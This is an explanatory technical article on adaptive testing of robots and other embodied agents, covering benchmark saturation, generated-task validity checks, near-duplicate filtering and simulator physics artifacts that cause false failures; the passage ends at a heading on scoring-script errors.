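# Adaptive testing of embodied agents: generating, running, analysing and evolving tests that target an agent's weaknesses

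## What adaptive testing of embodied agents is and why fixed benchmarks fall short

Adaptive testing of embodied agents is a way of evaluating robots, self-driving cars and similar systems in which the results of earlier tests shape the later ones. An *embodied agent* is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world through a body. Developers usually evaluate such agents on a *fixed benchmark*, a set of tests that its designers write once and give unchanged to every agent. Adaptive testing puts a *test loop* in its place: generate tasks, run the agent on them, work out why it failed, and write new tasks aimed at those failures. (Robotics also has the term "closed-loop control", which means that a robot corrects its own movements as it goes. That is a different thing.)

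### Putting a mug in a cupboard

A household robot with one arm and two cameras might be told to "put the mug in the cupboard". Its *policy* is the rule or trained model that turns its observations into actions. Many current policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), VLAs apply visual and semantic knowledge from the web to predicting robot actions. Some teams now control the arm with a general-purpose language model instead, which receives the images and issues movement commands through supporting software.

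Most of the testing happens in a *simulator*, a program that computes the physics of the kitchen and draws the images the cameras would capture. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from one starting state. The *success predicate* is a rule that determines from the state of the world whether the episode succeeded. For the mug, it might require that the mug's centre is inside the cupboard and that the gripper is no longer touching the mug.

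Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, put this into symbols. A task is a triple *T* = (*l*, *e*, *G*), where *l* is the instruction, *e* the environment and *G* the success predicate. The environment has three parts of its own, *e* = (*W*, *O*, *R*₀): the visual setting, the objects, and their starting arrangement. The score of a policy π on the task is then

*J*(π; *T*) = P[ *G*(*s*ₜ, *l*) = 1 for some *t* from 0 to *H* ]

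which is the probability that the predicate comes true at some moment before the step limit *H* runs out, with *s*ₜ standing for the state of the world at step *t*.

This formula only requires the goal to hold "at some moment", so a mug that rests on the shelf for one step and then rolls out counts as put away. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report from a team led by the company SenseTime, gives a real example from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household chores. Its bacon-cooking task ends in success as soon as the goal holds. Burned bacon still counts as "cooked", and the robot doesn't have to turn off the stove.

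Here is one pass through the loop for the mug task, with invented numbers. A *test generator* (a program, a search algorithm or a language model that produces the tests) makes a hundred kitchens, discarding any where no robot could do the task, such as one where the mug is too tall for the shelf. The kitchens differ in where the mug stands, which way its handle points, how far the cupboard door is open and what else is on the counter. The agent attempts each kitchen once while the software records images, commands, object positions and the predicate's result. Ninety episodes succeed and ten fail.

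In eight of the ten failures, the mug's handle pointed at the wall. The handle's direction may be the cause, but the mug may also have stood further back in those kitchens. So the tester reruns pairs of kitchens that differ only in the direction of the handle, and finds that whether the robot fails depends on that direction. The robot always reaches for the handle, even when there is no room for its fingers and it could grasp the rim instead.

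The last step is to evolve the tests. The generator turns the handle in steps of 15 degrees, with several episodes at each angle, and the agent's success rate crosses 50% at around 120 degrees. That angle lies on the *failure boundary*, the set of conditions at which the agent's success rate crosses a chosen level. Before the next round begins, the generator also writes a similar task, putting away a jug, to test whether the fault also affects other objects.

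In that next round, the success rate might well fall from 90% to 45%, even though the robot hasn't changed, because the tests have moved toward the cases where it fails. A score from a test loop therefore depends on both the agent and the test generator, which is the main way it differs from a benchmark score.

| | Fixed benchmark | Test loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The designers, before any agent runs | A test generator that follows the failures of one agent, the *target agent* |
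| When the tests change | With a new release, often years apart | Every round |
| What a score means | Success rate on one published set of conditions | Success rate on tests chosen because the target agent was likely to fail them |
| What can be compared | Any two agents that ran the same version under the same rules | Agents that ran the same frozen round; different rounds only through an *anchor set*, a few tests repeated unchanged |

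Adaptive testing makes results harder to compare, as the bottom row shows. Restoring comparability takes statistical work that a fixed benchmark doesn't require. The argument for accepting this drawback rests on what has happened to fixed benchmarks.

### How fixed tests wear out

LIBERO is the best-documented example. Released in June 2023, it has 40 simulated tasks in which a single robot arm handles household objects such as mugs, grouped into four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. It became the field's standard measure of progress. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. By then, scores had little room to rise. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran six current models on LIBERO and got averages between 96.5% and 98.1%.

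Scores that close together cannot show which agent is better. Jiang and colleagues checked claims of record scores on LIBERO and found that only 19.8% could be shown to be statistically significant from the published numbers. Most of the rest may be real improvements or noise, because papers that report only a single average don't give enough information to tell.

LIBERO is not unusual. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) placed 44 policies and the tasks of four benchmarks on one difficulty scale. They call a benchmark *saturated* once the best policy is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. Benchmarks that were hard when they came out became saturated 7 to 21 months later. One part of RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, was saturated on the day of its release. Of the four, only RoboDojo, from July 2026, is not yet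 saturated, and they forecast that it will be around September 2027.

Zhou and colleagues showed that saturation did not mean the models of 2025 had become good at household tasks. A LIBERO test task has the same instruction, visual setting, objects and success predicate as a task in the training data. Only the starting arrangement *R*₀ differs, and the difference is barely visible, so a policy can score well by replaying what it has practised.

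LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues' extension of the LIBERO benchmark, changes one part at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. They tested three well-known VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5), all of which score above 90% on plain LIBERO. Success rates fell close to zero when positions or tasks changed. The highest remaining rate was 0.38, which π0.5 achieved on the Goal suite when objects moved, while the other two scored 0. Changing the wording or the look of the objects lowered success much less, but Zhou and colleagues do not see this as a good sign. The robot still fetched the salad dressing when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, and when they removed the salad dressing, it closed its gripper where the bottle had been.

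Jiang and colleagues reasonably caution against reading too much into those collapses. The altered scenes lie outside LIBERO's training data, so a drop may reflect weak generalisation, which is a different fault from fitting the benchmark too closely. Their own evidence is a deliberately limited policy with about 90 million parameters, which cannot read language and looks up each task by its number. It scored 99.0%, 100.0% and 98.8% on three LIBERO suites, within a percentage point of the best published results, and 92.4% on the fourth. Since a policy this limited can score so highly, the scores alone cannot show that a robot is capable.

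They also drew new starting positions for LIBERO from the same generator and ran 10,000 episodes per policy. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point, so the policies had not memorised the individual test cases. On CALVIN, another manipulation benchmark, the official test always starts its blocks in the same poses, although the training data spreads them over a range. Resampling the poses from that range cut one policy's average from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. An adaptive testing loop therefore has to change the test conditions, because new samples from the same conditions reveal very little and will keep showing success.

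Harder fixed benchmarks, the usual answer, can quickly become too easy. A year after LIBERO-PRO's release, Cai and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on the changed-task and changed-position versions that the VLAs had failed. It succeeded in 786 of 800 episodes within the standard step limit, and in 794 (99.3%) when allowed up to ten times as many steps. On LIBERO-Long++, a more cluttered variant of the long tasks, the extra steps raised its success rate from 97.5% to 100%.

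Before the test, the model prepared a package of notes and reusable code, which then stayed frozen. For LIBERO-PRO, the package held no test episodes, but it did include notes on the same families of altered tasks, gathered in a separate exploration phase. The results are still remarkable, but they measure what a strong model can do after practising on the kind of change it will be tested on, which is easier than handling an unexpected change.

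The same team then had GPT-6 Astra control eight real robot set-ups, this time without demonstrations and normally with a one-hour time limit. It successfully picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials and folded cloth with one of the arms in 2 of 4, but failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts across three robots.

This result does not refute the 99.3%, because LIBERO-PRO contains no plugs and the move to real hardware took away the practice material along with the simulator. Eleven trials are also few, since a robot that succeeded one time in five would still fail eleven in a row about 9% of the time. But the plug trials do show that a near-perfect score is little evidence of how a robot will perform in conditions the benchmark leaves out. A fixed benchmark can't add those conditions, whereas an adaptive tester would try them next. It could start by varying the camera view,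 because Cai and colleagues noticed that success depended on it in a related task, putting a flower in a vase. A single arm could not see the vase's opening past the stem and dropped the flower beside the vase. A two-armed robot moved its free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, and got the flower in.

Cai and colleagues go further, arguing that established benchmarks give an agent demonstrations and a world that pauses while it thinks, so the score partly measures how well the agent exploits these advantages, and that making the tasks harder would not change this. That seems right, and it applies to test loops too. A loop that uses a paused simulator and a careless success predicate will look for weaknesses only under those conditions.

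### Five purposes that need different tests

People run test loops for at least five reasons: to find failures, to estimate how often an agent fails, to rank agents, to decide on a release, and to supply training tasks. One batch of tests usually can't serve all of these purposes.

Tests meant to find failures should concentrate on conditions where the agent seems likely to fail. For this purpose, one reproducible failure with a known cause is more useful than many uneventful successes, and the sample does not need to be balanced.

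A test set skewed toward an agent's weaknesses can't be used to estimate its failure rate unless someone corrects for the skew. Suppose the mug robot fails 60% of the time when the handle faces the wall and 2% of the time otherwise, and that handles face the wall in 5% of real kitchens. Its failure rate in use is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2%, or 4.9%. If the loop has drifted to a test set where 80% of the handles face the wall, the same robot fails 48.4% of the tests. Only the first figure measures how often the robot fails in use, because it is weighted by the *deployment distribution*, meaning how often each condition occurs where the agent will be used. In earlier work on language models, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that adding many adversarial examples to a test set will probably shift the data toward rare events.

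Ranking agents requires giving them all the same tests, at a difficulty where some succeed and others fail. Tests that an adaptive loop generated from agent A's failures are a poor choice for comparing A with agent B, because they target A's weaknesses but not B's, so B would rank higher even if the two were equally good.

A release decision has even stricter requirements. The developers have to set the pass mark before they see results, and the tests should include a *sealed holdout*, a set of tests from an independent source that have influenced neither the agent nor the generator. Showing with 95% confidence that the mug robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 representative episodes without a failure. Severity also matters, because a success predicate counts a dropped mug and a burner left on as one failure each.

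Tasks that the agent solves some of the time are the most useful for training, because it learns little from tasks it always or never solves. Once the agent has trained on a task, its score on that task is no longer independent evidence of its ability. If a team trains the agent on tasks from its adaptive testing loop and then reports scores on tasks from the same generator, those scores may only measure how well the agent has adapted to that generator.

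### Where the idea comes from, and how much of it machines do

Aviation was an early field to use adaptive testing. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for likely failures in prototypes of ACAS X, the system built to replace the one that now warns airline pilots of a collision. The search program uses reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and reward. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the general method. In the aircraft case, the program picks seeds for the simulator's random number generators to try to produce a near mid-air collision, in which two planes pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The reward is also higher for more probable sequences of events, which steers the search toward plausible accidents. Researchers soon applied the method to self-driving cars. In language processing, *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues,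 2021) uses people instead of a program to generate tests. Volunteers write examples that a target model gets wrong but another person gets right. Embodied testing has borrowed automatic search from Adaptive Stress Testing and the idea of a benchmark that changes over time from Dynabench.

Benchmark builders also choose how much of the work to automate. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of automation. At the *manual* level, experts write and inspect nearly everything. *Traditional automation* uses templates, scripts and solvers, for example to turn one mug task into a thousand by changing its parameters. At the *foundation-model-assisted* level, language or vision models propose tasks, scenes or success rules, and people decide what to accept. In *agentic closed-loop* construction, a system proposes tasks, tests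 them, diagnoses failures and revises the task set with limited human oversight.

Lai and colleagues stress that this is not a quality ranking, since a carefully kept set of scripted tasks can be more reliable than a badly audited agentic one. They regard present agentic systems as frontier examples that cannot yet replace ordinary benchmark governance. They also find that automation usually moves work from writing tasks to checking them rather than removing it, because a language model can easily produce an instruction about an object that is not in the room, or a goal that the simulator cannot represent.

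## Generating tests that are solvable and measure what they claim

A generated test can have two faults that a success rate does not reveal. The task may be impossible, so that every failure looks like a weakness of the agent. Or an agent may be able to complete the task without the ability the test is meant to measure, so success does not show that the agent has that ability. The form in which the generator writes its tests largely determines how many of these faults a program can catch.

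### Four ways to write down a test

According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a generated task has to specify a goal, an initial state, constraints and success conditions. Generators write these in four main forms, and many systems combine several.

The simplest way to represent a test is as a vector of physical parameters, such as a mug's position, the angle of its handle and the brightness of the lamp. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulation benchmark from NVIDIA, varies the camera, lighting, background and object positions in this way while keeping the task the same. A generator can change these numbers in small steps, which it needs to do to find a failure boundary. But the vector's entries are fixed, so the generator can't add a second mug or change the goal.

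A graph can represent a scene, with objects as nodes and relations such as "on" or "inside" as edges. The generator can then edit the graph to put a tray under a mug or replace the mug with a jug. In RoboLab, a language model proposes such relations and a solver turns them into coordinates. The simulator then runs for 300 steps under gravity. If any object moves more than about 2 cm, the model receives an error message (for example, that the apple fell off the plate) and tries again.

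In a planning language such as PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the goal is a logical formula, and each action is defined by what must be true before it and what changes after it. A program called a planner can then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If it finds one, the task is solvable, at least in the planner's simplified model, which includes physical details such as the gripper's width only if someone has specified them.

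Free text and code can express almost anything, but they are the hardest to check. In one system covered by the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the generated code for resetting a task and judging success ran without errors for 64% to 96% of tasks, depending on the model and prompt. Code that runs can still check the wrong thing. The RoboLab team (Yang, Dagli and colleagues) had OpenAI's o1 model write 812 tasks, then compare each instruction with its success code. o1 judged that the two matched fully in 76% of tasks and partly in nearly all the rest. Matches were weakest when the instruction named objects by colour. Since the same model wrote and judged the tasks, it may have missed some of its own mistakes. The tasks also used only 29% of the available success rules, and the team suspects that keeping to a few reliable rules raised the match rate.

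| Form | What the generator can vary | What a program can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter vector | Positions, angles, light, friction | Ranges, collisions, stability | A goal that no longer makes sense at the new values |
| Graph | Objects and their relations | Missing objects, impossible relations | Exact positions that are out of reach |
| Formal goal | Combinations of conditions, including who must know what | Syntax, existence of a plan | Physical details absent from the action descriptions |
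| Text or code | Almost anything | Whether the code runs | An instruction and a success rule that disagree |

### TEA: generating tasks from a new scene

Graphs are the basis of TEA, a system from He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents*. It is meant for testing an agent in the particular home where it will work, so it starts from a simulated scene with no tasks at all. A task is a pair of graphs:

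Task = (initial state, final state), where each state = (*V*, *E*, *A*)

*V* is the set of things involved, *E* the relations between them, and *A* the attributes of both. In object classification, for example, the initial state contains an object and a colour picture of it, and the final state also contains a label. The agent has to supply whatever the final state adds. This template becomes a concrete task once "object" refers to a particular object in the scene, such as an apple.

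TEA then works in a cycle:

1. **Explore.** The agent walks around at random while the simulator records images, depth, labels and object positions.
2. **Turn the data into tasks.** Fixed rules write the tasks whose answers a program can compute, such as counting. A vision-language model writes those that need natural wording, such as navigation commands.
3. **Filter.** TEA converts each task's image, command and label into embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for similar inputs) and averages the similarities for each pair of tasks. It sorts the tasks into five clusters and keeps one representative of each, because executing every task would make the number grow exponentially.
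4. **Execute.** The agent attempts the selected tasks. Its movements produce new data, from which step 2 makes new tasks.

TEA also makes tasks from existing ones without collecting any data. *Reuse* builds a simple task with material from a larger task whose graph contains the simple one. For example, a classification task can use a table already identified for a task about how two objects relate. *Recombination* swaps nodes of the same kind that have different attributes, so "find the object with this label" becomes "find the object in this picture".

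Two cycles in 10 scenes produced 87,876 tasks. To measure how many were near-duplicates, He and colleagues defined the maximum independent ratio:

MIR(α, τ) = |MIS(α, τ)| / |τ|

Here τ is the set of tasks and MIS is its largest subset in which no two tasks have a similarity above α = 0.8. The ratio was calculated only for tasks whose instructions a model had written. When GPT-4o wrote the instructions, the average ratio was 0.31 without TEA, 0.54 in TEA's first cycle and 0.68 in its second. In one scene, 2 of 108 tasks were independent without TEA, compared with 57 when TEA was used.

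Human reviewers checked a random tenth of an 848-task test set, about 85 tasks. They judged every task valid and said 90.8% would be of meaningful help at home. With a sample this small, even a perfect result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3.5%, or some 3,000 faulty tasks in the full collection.

He and colleagues then gave the test set to seven people and eight vision-language models, the newest from 2025:

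| Task | People | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 74.5% | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| Locate an object (overlap with the true area) | 49.1% | 43.7% | 4.7% |
| Judge whether an object is in the agent's view | 62.4% | 49.6% | 18.8% |
| Describe how two objects relate | 89.0% | 94.0% | 80.5% |
| Count objects reflected in mirrors | 83.0% | 98.0% | 87.0% |

In a separate set of 100 navigation tasks, GPT-4o reached the target within ten steps 62% of the time. It sometimes failed because it walked toward a reflection.

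The mirror result is misleading. Most scenes contain no mirror, so the correct answer is often zero, and a program that always answered zero would score well without any skill. People often overlooked the word "mirror" and counted the real objects. The low human score for naming household objects may also reflect bad pictures or doubtful labels. The reviewers' approval of a task therefore doesn't show that it measures the ability it is named after.

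### EnactToM: writing the goal first

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checks much more about each task. It is a benchmark of 300 tasks about theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know. Each task puts language-model agents, usually two or three, in a simulated house. The agents know different things, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages.

The goals use an operator K, where K(agent, fact) means that the agent knows the fact. Nesting K makes a task deeper, because one agent then has to know what another agent knows. Here is a small task in this form. Its goal comes from a worked example by Juneja and colleagues, and the rest is invented in the same style.

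```
Goal:     (and (is_on_top bowl_1 table_22)
               (K agent_0 (K agent_1 (is_on_top bowl_1 table_22)))
               (is_open cabinet_34))
Everyone: Get the house ready for the inspection.
agent_0:  You cannot enter the kitchen. The bowl belongs on table_22.
          cabinet_34 must end open. You can send one message.
agent_1:  You cannot enter the hallway. You can send two messages.
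Depth:    2
```

The bowl and the table are in the kitchen with agent_1, who doesn't know where the bowl belongs. Agent_0 has that information but is in the hallway with the cabinet. So agent_0 has to tell agent_1 where the bowl belongs, and agent_1 has to report back.

The generator is a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs, and it sees earlier tasks, mostly failed ones, as examples. It builds a task like this:

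1. **Write the formal goal.** The description and the private instructions (the "secrets") come afterwards. When the model wrote the description first, it invented requirements that no formula could express, such as that the agents "should feel satisfied with the arrangement".
2. **Parse it.** A program checks the syntax, confirms that every object exists in the scene, and counts how deeply the K operators are nested. It rejects the task if the depth differs from the one requested.
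3. **Look for a plan.** Ordinary planners cannot handle knowledge, so a compiler turns "agent_1 knows the bowl is on the table" into a plain true-or-false fact. An agent makes it true by observing the table from the same room, or by receiving a message, which uses up part of the sender's allowance. The planner can see all the secrets, so a plan proves that the task is possible but not that the agents could work it out.
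4. **Ask two judges.** Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 each score the task from 0 to 1 on eight criteria, such as whether every agent is necessary. Both must give an average of at least 0.65 and no score below 0.5.
5. **Reveal all the secrets.** Agents attempt the task with full information. If they still fail, the difficulty lies in something other than tracking knowledge, and the generator has to revise or drop the task.

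Juneja and colleagues use two judges because each missed a different kind of flaw. GPT-5.2 rarely flagged secrets that gave away the strategy, and Kimi-K2.5 accepted restrictions that made no difference to the task. The minimum score for each criterion also catches flawed tasks that the average would let through. One rejected task averaged exactly 0.65 across its eight scores, which was enough to pass, but it got 0.3 for its secrets, one of which told an agent how to relay information, and 0.4 for a room restriction that blocked nothing.

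Relaxing the check on secrets raised the average pass rate from 26.7% to 43.5%, because agents could then pass by following the instructions, without thinking about what their partners knew. A tester who saw only the scores might have mistaken the increase for better teamwork.

When tasks were generated without the run that reveals all secrets, the agents used for that check could not solve 51% of them even with full information. A stronger agent might have succeeded, so the check also discards some good tasks, and the benchmark can't contain anything physically harder than those agents can manage. This limit on physical difficulty is acceptable in a test of theory of mind, but it would defeat the purpose of a test of grasping.

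The checks seem to work. The team examined 50 tasks by hand, and 49 needed the stated depth of reasoning. In the other task, both agents could walk into the room and see the fact themselves. Checking accounts for most of the expense. A task that passes generation costs about $0.74, and one that passes every stage, including final curation, costs about $9.70.

### When the scene gives the task away

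Many robot benchmarks claim to test whether a robot follows instructions. If the kitchen contains one mug and one open cupboard, "put the mug in the cupboard" tells the robot little that it couldn't guess. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this with *scene entropy*, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the starting scene is known:

*H*(*T* | *S*) = −Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₜ *p*(*t* | *s*) log₂ *p*(*t* | *s*)

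Here *p*(*s*) is the share of training demonstrations that use scene *s*, and *p*(*t* | *s*) is the share of those that show task *t*. A scene with only one task has an entropy of 0 bits, and a scene with 16 equally common tasks has an entropy of 4 bits. LIBERO's Spatial and Object suites score 0 bits, Long scores 0.2 and Goal scores 3.3, so its four suites average 0.88 bits. RoboFollow's scenes average 3.78 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tasks.

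Policies' behaviour is consistent with these numbers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes tests of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT that kept the scene but took the instruction from another task. The policy followed the new instruction in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, but ignored it in LIBERO-Spatial, where the layout is enough to identify the task. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), when the instruction named a different visible object, every policy tested still mostly went for the one it associated with the scene.

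A simple way to check whether a task tests language is to remove the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of episodes on 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the version with instructions, so those tasks barely test language. In RoboFollow, giving π0.5 an empty instruction cut its score on familiar spatial tasks from 99.1% to 16.0%, so it does need the instruction for those tasks.

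A policy can depend on an instruction without understanding it, and RoboFollow has four levels to separate the two. L0 repeats the training conditions. L1 keeps the instruction but swaps objects, L2 keeps the layout but combines familiar words in new ways, and L3 changes both. Suppose a policy has learned to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball". At L1 the red ball changes places with a green one, so the policy should take a different block. On these spatial tasks, π0 fell from 98.2% to 0.0%, and π0.5 from 99.1% to 45.5%. π0 seems to have used the instruction as a label for a movement it had practised.

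These percentages are *intent scores*, which give credit for attempting the right thing even if the robot then fumbles. A separate *execution score* records whether it completed the step. Across all levels, π0.5 averaged 55.7% for intent and 53.0% for execution, so most of its lost points came from wrong choices. RoboFollow also requires only movements the policy has practised, so unfamiliar movements can't explain the failures.

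The fine-tuning data may still explain part of the collapse. Where the layout stayed the same in training, objects moved only 1–2 cm between episodes, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether more varied layouts would help. These policies failed to follow instructions after this particular training, but that doesn't mean such models can't learn to.

### Shortcuts and missing skills

An agent can also reach the goal by an easier route than the one the test was designed around. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles for two-armed robots, such as picking up a bank card lying flat on a table. The intended solution is to push the card over the edge and grip it there. Before accepting a task, a language-model verifier checks that the simulator can represent it, that the intended solution is physically realistic and that no other solution is much easier.

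The generator then changes the scene to block the old solution, add objects that only look useful, or add clutter. The goal and the success predicate stay the same, so people had to check only 30 scripts for 200 tasks. But an error in one script affects almost seven tasks on average, and changing the scene may create a new way to satisfy the old predicate.

RoboWits also shows how a missing skill can be mistaken for poor reasoning. Some altered tasks require movements, such as scooping, that never appear in the training demonstrations. The success rate of π0 fell from 13.4% on the original tasks to 9.3% on the altered ones, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate missing skills from poor reasoning as causes. A policy built on GPT-6 Astra used no demonstrations, and its success rate fell from 35.0% to 27.7%. Missing demonstrations can't explain that drop, but chance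 might, because each original task had ten trials and each altered task had five.

### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicate tests make a score look more precise than it is. If only 2 of 108 tasks are distinct, a success rate over all 108 gives little more information than a rate over those two, and the kind of task with the most copies dominates the average.

*A2Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found overlap and uneven coverage in ten benchmarks that ask vision-language models questions about physical scenes. One pair of benchmarks overlapped by 91%. Across all ten, 43.1% of the 24,519 questions were about spatial relations and only 1.5% were about physical cause and effect.

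The system has language models agree on a list of eight abilities and vote on which ones each question needs. Within each ability, it groups the questions into 500 clusters by the similarity of their text and images, and keeps the question nearest the centre of each cluster. If an ability has fewer than 500 questions, the system keeps them all. The resulting 3,781 questions rank 13 models in almost the same order as the full set does, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be identical), and run 3.4 to 4.6 times faster.

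So most of the questions were redundant. The evidence that the smaller set is also more accurate is weaker. It correlates with human rankings of the models at 0.85, against 0.83 for the full set, and that difference is too small to mean much with only 13 models.

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to questions, and using it on physical episodes needs care. An image encoder produces almost identical outputs for two tests whose mug handles differ in angle by 15 degrees, but the robot may succeed in one and fail in the other. A filter based on appearance would delete the pair that locates the failure boundary. Tests can also be worded differently but require nearly the same movements. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore measured diversity both by how much the task descriptions differ and by how poorly a model trained to predict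 the robot's movements and their effects performs on the recorded data. Of the three task generators they compared, RoboGen did well on diversity of wording, while GenSim and BBSEA did better on diversity of movement. For a test loop, it makes sense to compare tests by their conditions and movements, and to mark deliberate near-copies as pairs so that nobody counts them as independent evidence.

### Checks for a new test

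The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so that most bad tests fail before they use much simulator time.

| Check | How to run it | Symptom when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The test is well formed | Parse it and look up every object in the scene | Episodes crash, or fail before the agent moves |
| The scene is stable | Let it settle under gravity before the agent starts | Objects fall or drift by themselves |
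| The test is new | Compare it with existing tests by conditions and movements | The average shifts sharply when one group of similar tests is removed |
| Success takes effort | Run an agent that does nothing or always gives the same answer | That agent scores well, as "zero" would in TEA's mirror task |
| The predicate matches the instruction | Try it on episodes that a person has marked as successes and failures | Videos and scores disagree |
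| The task is solvable | Find a plan, then have a person or a capable agent complete it in the simulator | Every agent scores zero, however strong |
| The target ability is necessary | Remove the instruction, the messages or whatever else the test depends on | The score barely changes |
| No shortcut exists | Watch successful episodes for unintended solutions | Agents succeed without doing the hard part |
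| Other abilities are not the obstacle | Remove only the difficulty under test, as EnactToM does by revealing the secrets | The agent fails the easier version too |

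## Running the tests so that a failure can be blamed on the agent

An agent can perform well on a solvable, well-designed test and still be recorded as failing because of a fault in the test setup. The fault can be in the physics engine (the part of the simulator that computes motion and contact), the interface that delivers camera images to the policy and turns its outputs into motor commands, or the script that evaluates the success predicate.

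On a fixed benchmark, such a fault may lower every agent's score by a few points. It does more harm in a test loop, because the generator's only feedback is that a test failed. Suppose a simulator bug knocks the mug away in every kitchen with a wire shelf, while the mug robot's real weakness is handles that face the wall, which it fails on 60% of the time. A generator that searches for failures will favour wire shelves, because they always produce one, and will go on to generate wire shelves of every size. Training can fix the robot's trouble with handles but usually not the failures caused by the bug, so the share of false failures grows from round to round.

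In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) measured how often self-driving failures found in one simulator recur in others. They used an evolutionary search to find roads on which three lane-keeping systems left their lane. They then ran a sample of the failures from one simulator five times in each of two others, and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 47% were valid. When the search ran each road in two simulators and favoured roads on which their results agreed, 70% of the failures recurred in the third.

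Part of that improvement is automatic, because those failures had already occurred in two simulators and only had to recur in one more. A failure in a single simulator may also be a real weakness that only that simulator's graphics expose. Still, a team with one simulator would have spent about half its follow-up work on failures that didn't occur reliably elsewhere.

### When the physics engine throws the can out

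*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a common false failure to one number in a physics engine. In one episode of RoboTwin 2.0, a policy called LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond physics step, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket and the benchmark records a failure. The paper calls this a *contact artifact*, meaning motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity can explain.

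Their auditing tool, SimuGuard, works in four steps:

1. **Record.** It stores the motor commands, the contacts, and the position and speed of every object at each physics step.
2. **Flag.** It looks for an object that has just touched something, moves faster than 0.5 m/s and changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. It drops the case unless the object's peak speed exceeds 1.5 × √(2*g*Δ*z*), where √(2*g*Δ*z*) is the speed the object would gain by falling through the height Δ*z* that it dropped. It also drops cases where the robot pushed the object by way of something else, such as the basket.
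3. **Replay.** It rebuilds the scene and applies the recorded commands from the first step, which reproduces the episode exactly.
4. **Rerun with one change.** It repeats the replay with one physics setting altered, usually the maximum speed at which the engine pushes overlapping objects apart.

The cause was how the physics engine, PhysX 5.3.1, handles small triangles. It represents objects as small pieces and ignores a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c* if |*ab* × *ac*|² ≤ 2⁻²³, with lengths in metres. That limit doesn't scale with the object, and even a right triangle with two 1.8 cm sides falls below it. Near the thin wall of a basket, the engine can therefore report a deep overlap (median 21.5 mm) between pieces that are about 15 mm apart. It removes the false overlap in one step, which launches the can. Lowering the limit to 2⁻⁴⁶, as later versions of PhysX do, removed all 20 false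 contacts that the team recomputed and kept the 4 real ones.

The artifacts were concentrated in five tasks that place objects in thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes in these tasks (17%), and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. In the other 45 tasks it failed 146 of 1,800 episodes (8%), and only 12 of those failures contained one. Dropping the affected episodes raises the overall score from 90.8% to 93.0%, a change few readers of a results table would notice. But a test loop that targets weaknesses would concentrate on the container tasks because of their higher failure rate, and most of the failures it found there would contain an artifact.

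An artifact in a failed episode needn't have caused the failure. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 failures with a limit on how fast the engine separated the ejected object, 21 became successes. An artifact can also cause a success, since a can that flies out sometimes lands back in the basket, and 10 of 19 successes with an artifact became failures. New runs with the corrected engine are better evidence than replays. In those runs, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 container episodes, up from 89, while its result on 39 other tasks hardly changed (719 of 780, compared with 721).

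MuJoCo, the engine behind LIBERO, produced far fewer artifacts, only 2 in 400 episodes. In one, the gripper was moving a mug into a microwave when the engine reported a contact 243 mm deep, although its own distance measurement gave 1.4 mm, and the mug shot out of the gripper.

The flags need human review. On the can task, engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flags were real.

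### Errors in the scoring script

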